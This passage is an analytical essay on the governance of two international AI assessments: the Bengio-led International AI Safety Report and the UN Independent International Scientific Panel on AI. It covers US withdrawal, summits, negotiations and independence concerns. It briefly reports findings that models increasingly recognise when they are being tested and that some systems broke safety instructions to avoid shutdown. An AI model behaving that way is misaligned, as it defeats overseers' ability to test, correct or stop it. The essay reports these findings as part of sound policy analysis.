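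The report also used forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted forecasts in 2023, but the Bletchley mandate did not require them. Bengio said this research made the possible outcomes more specific. The executive summary still gives a very broad range, treating a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration by 2030 as all plausible.

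The report had a separate extended summary for policymakers. Its name resembles that of the IPCC's summaries, but it did not need approval from any government.

### What happened to the rules

The rules of February 2024 applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the UK was supposed to review and update the rules before any further reports. As of October 2025, the UK government's public log showed only one change since February 2024, a new list of panel members. The account in the new edition is therefore the best guide to how the team worked.

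| | Rules of February 2024 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last word on the text | The Chair | The writers "jointly had full discretion", led by the Chair, who keeps ultimate responsibility |
| Role of the panel | Advises on content; members may have dissent noted | Advises on content; gave "technical feedback only" |
| Scope | The Chair decides | General-purpose AI, emerging risks only |
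| Review by civil society and companies | No provision | 48 organisations |
| Policy | Neutral, no recommendations | No specific recommendations |
| Secretariat | The UK provides it | Nine people from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the institute Bengio founded |

The new wording about the writers sounds more collegial, but it doesn't cover disagreements with Bengio. He presumably still settles them, since he is still responsible for the whole text.

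The line about technical feedback matters more to governments. The new edition's list of contributors also states, as both Key Updates did, that the panel "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach". A panel member can therefore correct a claim about cyberattacks without committing their government to doing anything about them. This probably made it easier for wary governments to stay involved.

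### The United States leaves the list

The American panel member, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, was still on the UK government's list in July 2025. Both Key Updates give the number of countries on the panel as 30, so the US was probably still a member in November. The February edition lists 29 countries and leaves out the US.

Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back the final report, though he said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions. He has not said publicly what they objected to, if anything, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

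It is not obvious what the US declined to sign, because the 2024 rules include no step at which governments sign or approve the text. The new edition also has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. As far as is visible, the other 29 countries nominated someone to the panel and let the writers list them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a notice on Bengio's website, likewise describes 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU as each nominating a representative.

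Other descriptions make this sound like more than it is. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October that the first Key Update kept the "backing of 30 countries". The February press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more carefully describes the report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" of nominees. The common figure of "over 30" is right only if it includes the three international organisations.

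Some governments did more than nominate an adviser. The British and Indian ministers for AI, Kanishka Narayan and Ashwini Vaishnaw, each wrote a foreword. *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the findings to the public and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu. Governments can do all this without accepting any particular finding, so their "backing" means support for the exercise.

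The American decision seems more likely to have come from a general avoidance of international projects of this kind than from an objection to something in the text. In September 2025 the US had opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance at the UN Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and in January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the IPCC. If it had disputed a particular finding, it could have asked for a printed dissent, as Ireland did in 2024, but the contents page of the new edition lists no section of differing views.

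The US endorsed the Delhi declaration about two weeks later, though, so general hostility to international texts can't be the whole explanation. Neither the declaration nor the Report is binding. The difference may be their subject, since Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### Did the Chair's control protect the text?

The Report came out before the summit with its main warnings intact. It said that several companies had released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. No delegation could have delayed these findings. At the IPCC, by contrast, a government that dislikes a summary can do more damage to its wording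 by staying in the negotiations than by leaving them.

Outsiders can't tell whether American comments changed the text before the US dropped out, because nobody had to publish those comments. Environmental impact, one of the subjects dropped from this edition, is also one the US reportedly wanted kept out of the Paris statement. This is probably a coincidence, since Bengio gave other reasons for narrowing the scope, and a team trying to please Washington would be unlikely to have kept the chapter on loss of control.

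It was also a fairly easy test, because the US did not host the Secretariat and the process did not need US approval. The team also kept much of the American expertise it needed: nine of the writers worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. A British withdrawal would be far more serious, because it would remove most of the Secretariat.

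The Report lost some of its authority. The United States, which has the leading AI developers, no longer supports the common account of what their products might do, and an American official can now dismiss the findings without contradicting a colleague on the panel. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

### The Report in Delhi

The Delhi summit ran from 16 to 21 February and was much larger than Bletchley. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The hosts wanted to show how AI could help people, especially in poorer countries.

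The Report got a better hearing than it had in Paris, at least in the panel discussions. Bengio presented it on 20 February at a session with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development; Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute; and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report. That evening Gregory Allen of CSIS told another audience that all conversations about AI governance must now rest on it. In Digital Watch's transcript of that event, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Clare describes the Report as "kind of trying to be like the IPCC report". The moderator of a third session praised the Report as a meaningful contribution from middle powers and developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

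Allen's praise is more informative than most of the compliments the Report received at the Seoul summit, because he did not contribute to it. His account of that summit had mentioned the Report only in passing.

The countries held the summit proper on 19 February, the day before Bengio's and Clare's sessions. The final text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (AI Impact Summit, 2026), does not mention the Report or contain the words "frontier" or "safety". In the nearest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

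The omission is odd because the signatories take note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions, a set of principles for reskilling workers and two playbooks. They could easily have added the Report, for which India's minister had written a foreword. An almost final draft dated 10 February, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), already leaves out the Report, which had been published a week earlier.

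The embassy of India in Belgrade published a version with 89 endorsers, including China, the UK and the US. Brookings counted over 90 in March. The US signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. A reference to the Report might have kept the US from signing, but there is no evidence that anyone proposed one.

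AI companies also promised less than they had in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release models that exceeded them. In Delhi they promised to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The think tank adds that several companies had still not published the safety plans they promised in Seoul, so the earlier commitments may have been stronger mainly in their wording.

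Teo gave a practical reason why warnings about frontier AI may not hold ministers' attention. Her counterparts in Southeast Asia were most upset about AI-generated images that harm women and children, because voters complained about them. She warned that the conversation might "feel too theoretical" if experts ignored such problems. The Report covers harmful images, but it doesn't compare policies, so a minister couldn't use it to decide whether watermarks or a new law would work better.

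### Policy options without recommendations

Bengio made a proposal at the same session that would fill this gap. Scientists, including economists and social scientists, would set out reasonable policy options, one of which might be to do nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without recommending any. The summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) credits the idea to both Bengio and Nelson, but in the transcript Bengio proposes it.

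Nelson was more cautious. She praised the Report for not directing policy, though she noted that its sections end with "some nods to policy". She hoped solid evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines". Speaking after Bengio, she discussed common standards for testing AI and did not take up his proposal.

Suppose a government is worried that openly released models could help people make biological weapons. Scientists might give it four options:

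- do nothing for now;
- require developers to test each model before release;
- let only approved researchers download the most capable models;
- leave the models alone and tighten controls on the materials needed for a weapon.

For each option, they would estimate how much it would reduce the danger, what it would cost and how it would affect research. A minister would find this much more useful than a chapter on open models. The IPCC already assesses options for cutting emissions in a similar way.

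Listing policy options would probably not break the letter of the 2024 rules, which forbid recommendations. But the rules also require the Report to be "neutral on policy issues", and choosing which options to list is not entirely neutral. Some readers would think the list timid if it left out a ban on open release, while others would find including one alarmist. Comparing the options' costs would also require assessing the benefits of AI, which the Bletchley mandate left out.

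Scarce evidence is another difficulty. Bengio told the same audience that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only "things that they're totally sure about". Few people could meet that standard when predicting the effects of an AI law, because governments have passed so few. The writers would have to give ranges and explain their assumptions, as they already do with forecasts.

The governance would also be harder to defend. At the IPCC, governments approve the summaries that contain policy options. Here Bengio would make the final choice of options, and he has publicly called for red lines and an international enforcer. He acknowledged at the session that he is biased, like everyone else, and said scientists therefore need a group to catch each other's mistakes. A group does this fairly well for factual claims, but AI safety researchers may share a view of which policies are reasonable.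 Governments that joined the panel to give technical feedback might object to being named in a document that compares laws.

A separate team could avoid some of these problems by taking the Report's findings as given and publishing the options under its own name. Bengio did not say who should write the options.

### The position in December 2026

Bengio's last announced extension as Chair covered only 2025, but he was still Chair in February 2026. He said in Delhi that he was committed to supporting such reports in future. The UK still provided most of the Secretariat and owned the copyright. Two years after the UK first promised to look into the Report's future, the countries had not moved it to a permanent international host.

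As of early December 2026, it is unclear when a third full report will appear, who will host it and who will pay. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, so a new edition early that year would fit the pattern so far. Bengio is also responsible for another assessment as co-chair of the UN Panel, which published its preliminary report on 1 July, according to Mila.

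## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. All 193 UN members could take part in the appointments, so the UN Panel has a much broader political base than the International AI Safety Report. But governments do not approve the Panel's reports and have no right to comment on drafts, although their nominees have that right for the International AI Safety Report.

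### From a recommendation to a resolution

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It suggested a scientific panel in its interim report, as Pouget and colleagues note, and recommended one in its final report of September 2024. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which countries committed to the panel and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they would discuss the panel's findings.

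The Compact left the design to later negotiations. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the first draft, from March 2025, which split the panel into two committees. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people, and the Secretary-General would appoint an expert committee of 20. By August the negotiators had settled on a single panel of 40.

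Negotiators disagreed about how independent the panel should be of governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel for giving administrative guidance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The IPCC's founders had responded to similar distrust among developing countries by making governments members, but the UN's negotiators mostly kept governments out of the AI panel.

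The negotiators also tightened the limit on military subjects. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The United Nations draft of 17 July applied the limit directly to the panel's work.

On 26 August, the General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up their main demands. The United States did not ask for a vote, though it was willing to object alone. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against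 it.

### 117 votes to 2

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it eight days later. The United States requested a recorded vote, in which 117 members voted in favour, 2 voted against and 2 abstained. The other 72 members did not vote.

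WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The countries that did not support the list gave their reasons, where they gave any, in the debate summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*:

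- **The United States** voted against, calling the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.
- **Paraguay** also voted against, but the summary records no explanation from it.
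- **Ukraine** abstained, although it supported the UN Panel. It objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.
- **Tunisia** abstained, again with no explanation in the summary.

The American complaint about regulation applies poorly to the UN Panel, which has no power to regulate. The complaint about the UN's mandate is more serious, because a careful report will not win over a government that does not want the UN to work on AI at all. Two of the Panel's 40 members are nevertheless American, and because members serve in a personal capacity, the US could not withdraw them by voting no.

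Ukraine's problem was that the Assembly voted on the whole list, so a country could not reject one person without rejecting the other 39.

### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly's four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) answers most of the eight questions that apply to the IPCC, but it lets the panel decide how to write and agree on its reports.

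| Question | The UN Panel | Closer to the IPCC than the Report is? |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the assessment? | The UN General Assembly | Yes |
| Who picks the authors? | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the Assembly appoints them | Yes, since governments have a formal role |
| Who has the last word on the text? | The members | No |
| What is in scope? | The opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Yes, because it is broad |
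| Does it recommend policy? | No; its reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | About the same |
| What sources may it use? | "Existing research", with no rule on peer review | No |
| How often does it report? | Once a year, with shorter briefs on single topics | No |
| Who pays and who hosts? | Voluntary donors pay; the UN hosts the secretariat | Yes |

Governments have a good deal of power over who writes the UN Panel's reports but almost none over their conclusions. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. They met it on 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before the first report came out. But delegates cannot hold up a sentence in a report the way Saudi Arabia did in Madrid.

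The members' terms end in February 2029. Governments may decide sooner whether to continue the present arrangements, when they review the Compact in the session that starts in September 2027. A government that disliked the panel's findings could use that review to seek new rules, though it would need support from many others.

The resolution also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve on the panel.

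The rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it does not exclude people who work for AI companies. One company could in principle have two employees on the panel.

Funding is another weakness. The resolution requires the secretariat to work "within existing resources", with no new budget. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided the contributions are public. The IPCC's experience shows that depending on contributions can leave an assessment vulnerable, although the IPCC at least relies on governments and not on the industry it studies.

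### Why some experts wanted two reports

Pouget and colleagues published their advice in August 2024, while countries were still negotiating the Compact. They argued that no single body could produce an assessment that was fast, scientifically rigorous and politically accepted. Involving more countries in the drafting and covering more of their concerns wins support but slows the work and can dilute the text. Requiring peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes much of the newest evidence.

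The first full edition of the Report was out of date when it appeared, even though no government had to approve it. Several rounds of review and a session to agree on the summary would have added months.

The argument shows that every assessment body has to give something up, but not quite that one body could never strike an acceptable balance. Pouget and colleagues conceded that the UN could conceivably run both kinds of assessment, but thought it would do so badly because the political work would compromise the independence of the scientific work and overstretch the staff.

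They therefore proposed a broad UN report and a separate, narrow one by independent academics. Governments would help write the UN report over several years, but might only endorse the questions that the academics' report addressed.

The independent report would continue the Bletchley series, but with a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered three candidates and found problems with each. The network of AI safety institutes had useful technical knowledge but few members. The OECD had long experience of producing annual expert reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, was more independent and inclusive, but its funding was less secure.

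The two teams would share some advisers or staff, hold joint events and perhaps sign an agreement under which the UN formally asked for the independent report. They should not become too dependent on each other, since a delay or political dispute in one could spread to the other. A report can also influence the UN without any formal link. The British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change did so because people found it useful.

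### What the UN built instead

The UN adopted the broad scope that Pouget and colleagues wanted, but not their process. They had warned that a scientist-led report under the UN's name might dilute the discussion of risk and still fail to win governments' support. There are now two scientist-led reports, each meant to appear about once a year. Neither gives governments a share in the drafting that would make it hard for them to disown the findings.

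They had also looked at the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, where governments review drafts but do not approve them. They thought this worked because the science was fairly stable and the committee avoided questions about economic benefits. Neither condition holds for AI, and the UN Panel gives governments an even smaller role.

Lucia Velasco and colleagues take the opposite view and call the choice of an independent panel "a good one". They argue that scientists who are separate from policymaking can diagnose a problem without having to recommend a solution. Velasco works for the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, so this is partly a defence of her employer's project. The reasoning is sound, but it explains only why people might trust the findings, not why a reluctant government would use them.

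### A two-thirds vote on the text

In April 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed putting the political and scientific work back into one body, with a separate part for each. They wanted to give governments some control without letting one of them block everything. Robert Trager also co-wrote the earlier paper by Pouget and colleagues.

The General Assembly would elect forty governments to an advisory council for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no current ties to government or industry, would draft the annual report with help from four working groups. Companies would have their own advisory council, and a few industry experts could join each working group.

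The council would start from the experts' draft. Any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 governments voted. Adopting the report would take the same majority if the council could not reach consensus.

If two governments wanted to delete a warning that AI systems might escape human control, at the IPCC they could keep objecting until time ran out. Under the Oxford scheme, the warning would be published after they lost the vote, and they would add a footnote. The same rule would quickly have ended the argument in Madrid, where only a couple of delegations held out.

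The scheme is less reassuring when a large majority of governments is wrong. At the IPCC, the authors can reject wording they consider inaccurate. Morse and colleagues include no such veto and would let 27 governments overrule the experts. Fourteen governments could also block the report's adoption. The experts might soften a finding in advance to avoid either outcome, without outsiders ever knowing.

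These problems look fixable, for instance by letting the experts publish their original wording beside any amendment. The negotiators instead chose not to give governments a vote. They also rejected the ban on experts with ties to industry, so the panel is better protected from governments than the Oxford version but more exposed to companies.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The members first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. To prepare it, members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa told reporters at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half (United Nations transcript).

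That is about a quarter of the time Bengio's team had for the interim report in 2024, and the result is correspondingly short. It has fewer than 40 pages of main text for seven areas:

| Area | An example of what the members found |
|---|---|
| AI science and its likely direction | In one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins |
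| The economy | Nobody can yet say whether gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth |
| Security, systems and the environment | AI is making it easier to develop dangerous biological agents, but the size of the risk is poorly understood |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Decisions about how to design and deploy systems are the main causes of harm |
| Culture, personal autonomy and child safety | Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while but may also create dependency |
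| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 kinds of governance tool exist, and few people measure whether they work |

The panel's broad scope addresses the oldest complaint about the Report, that it covers only risks. It also includes problems that a study of frontier risks would probably miss. The members describe how a machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Information about such errors may be more urgent for a health ministry in the region than a forecast of superintelligence.

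The main finding about safeguards is that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's capacity to measure or govern them. The members warn that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The members also share the second full report's concern that leading systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The United Nations (2026) went slightly further in its press release, saying safeguards "cannot" keep pace, which sounds like a permanent limit.

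These warnings are stronger than the diluted account of risk that Pouget and colleagues feared. But the UN Panel has been working for only a few months, and governments have not yet had a chance to change its membership or rules.

### How firm is the consensus?

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that 40 people from different backgrounds tend to settle near the centre, so the text contains the minimum on which they all agree. The disclaimer describes a weaker agreement, a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. It also refers to the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

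Readers cannot tell which points the members disputed. The contents page lists no section on differing views, and the two short paragraphs on process do not explain how members settled disagreements or mention outside reviewers. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on such procedures and publish them. These omissions may be excusable in a rushed first report, but the first comprehensive report, due in 2027, will need a fuller account.

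Critics have focused on the members' independence. A week after the panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the members had not made clear how they understood, secured or demonstrated their independence. The panel's report supports this complaint because it lists the members by country and does not name their employers.

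The UN is another possible source of influence. Nine UN officials served as rapporteurs, although the resolution bars UN staff from membership. Three people from the UN's university helped with drafting but answered to the members on questions of substance, a sensible protection. The report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. That may be true, but it comes close to recommending a platform that would benefit the UN.

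The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private body, the Omidyar Network Fund. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they do show that publishing donors' names is not enough to settle doubts about the donors.

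Other critics objected to the report's content. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) agreed with the finding that design and deployment decisions cause most of the harm, but thought the report obscured the people who make them.

### The Geneva dialogue

Bengio and Ressa's panel presented the report to governments on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Guterres had already told governments not to wait, and said "We can no longer say we did not know," in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

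The response was polite and rather general. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the EU's representative asked for independent science that governments could trust as a starting point, and warned countries not to compete by lowering their standards. The United States attended despite its vote in February, but sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

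More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. This matters for both reports because ministers who mainly want access to AI may think a warning about losing control of it does not concern them. The UN Panel is better placed to hold their attention because it also covers unequal access. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%.

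Participants in a private discussion on 23 July were fairly positive, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that does not name speakers. Several thought the report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building and into safety, and some saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what would follow.

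Under the resolution, the first Dialogue leads only to a summary by its co-chairs. After the second, in New York in May 2027, its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments. The IPCC's reports inform negotiations on a climate treaty, where a disputed finding can affect what countries have to do. Nobody is negotiating an equivalent treaty on AI at the UN, so governments have less reason to dispute the UN Panel's text or to read it.

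At the launch, a journalist asked Bengio whether climate scientists had shown that describing a problem is not enough. He replied that facts and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", giving the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries as an example. The Dialogue would deal with preferences. This is a good argument for keeping governments out of the drafting, but it depends on the Dialogue actually dealing with those preferences.

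### One scientist, two reports

Bengio now leads both assessments. He has the final say on the Report, but he co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa, and they need broad agreement from its 38 other members, whom he did not choose.

The arrangement has practical advantages. Bengio had already produced several reports on tight deadlines, which must have helped a new panel with only a few months to write its first. He also knows what each team is covering, and he narrowed the second full report partly to complement the UN's work. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two bodies to share some people for this reason. The Report may also gain some standing with countries that never had a seat on its Expert Advisory Panel.

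Readers usually take agreement between two assessments as a sign that both are right, but it is a weaker sign if the same person led both. The UN Panel takes the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the Report and cites the Report for its finding that present governance tools are fragmented and insufficient. Its reference list includes the same edition of the Report twice. Participants in the July discussion thought views of AI risk were converging internationally, partly because the two reports raised similar issues. Some of that convergence may be Bengio and his sources reaching the same audience through both reports.

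Because of this overlap, a mistake in one document could pass into the other, and fewer people would be in a position to notice. The overlap does not make the shared findings wrong. Forty people from 37 countries had to broadly accept the UN version, and many of them had no part in the Report.

Political objections to one body could spread to the other in the same way. The United States has declined to back the Report and voted against the UN Panel, apparently for broader reasons than Bengio's involvement. Another government that objected to his support for red lines and an international enforcer could now cite that support to dismiss both. Doubts about the UN Panel's donors might also reduce trust in the Report, even though its funding is different.

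According to Mila, the UN Panel's next annual report will inform the New York meeting in May 2027. The next AI summit is in Geneva the same year, so Bengio may have to finish two reports within months of each other, for bodies that are supposed to check their facts independently.

The benefits probably outweighed these drawbacks in the first year, because the UN Panel needed someone who could get a report out. They are a weaker reason for a permanent arrangement. If the countries behind the Report chose another chair for the next edition and kept Bengio as an adviser, the two teams could still coordinate, and their agreement would be more convincing.
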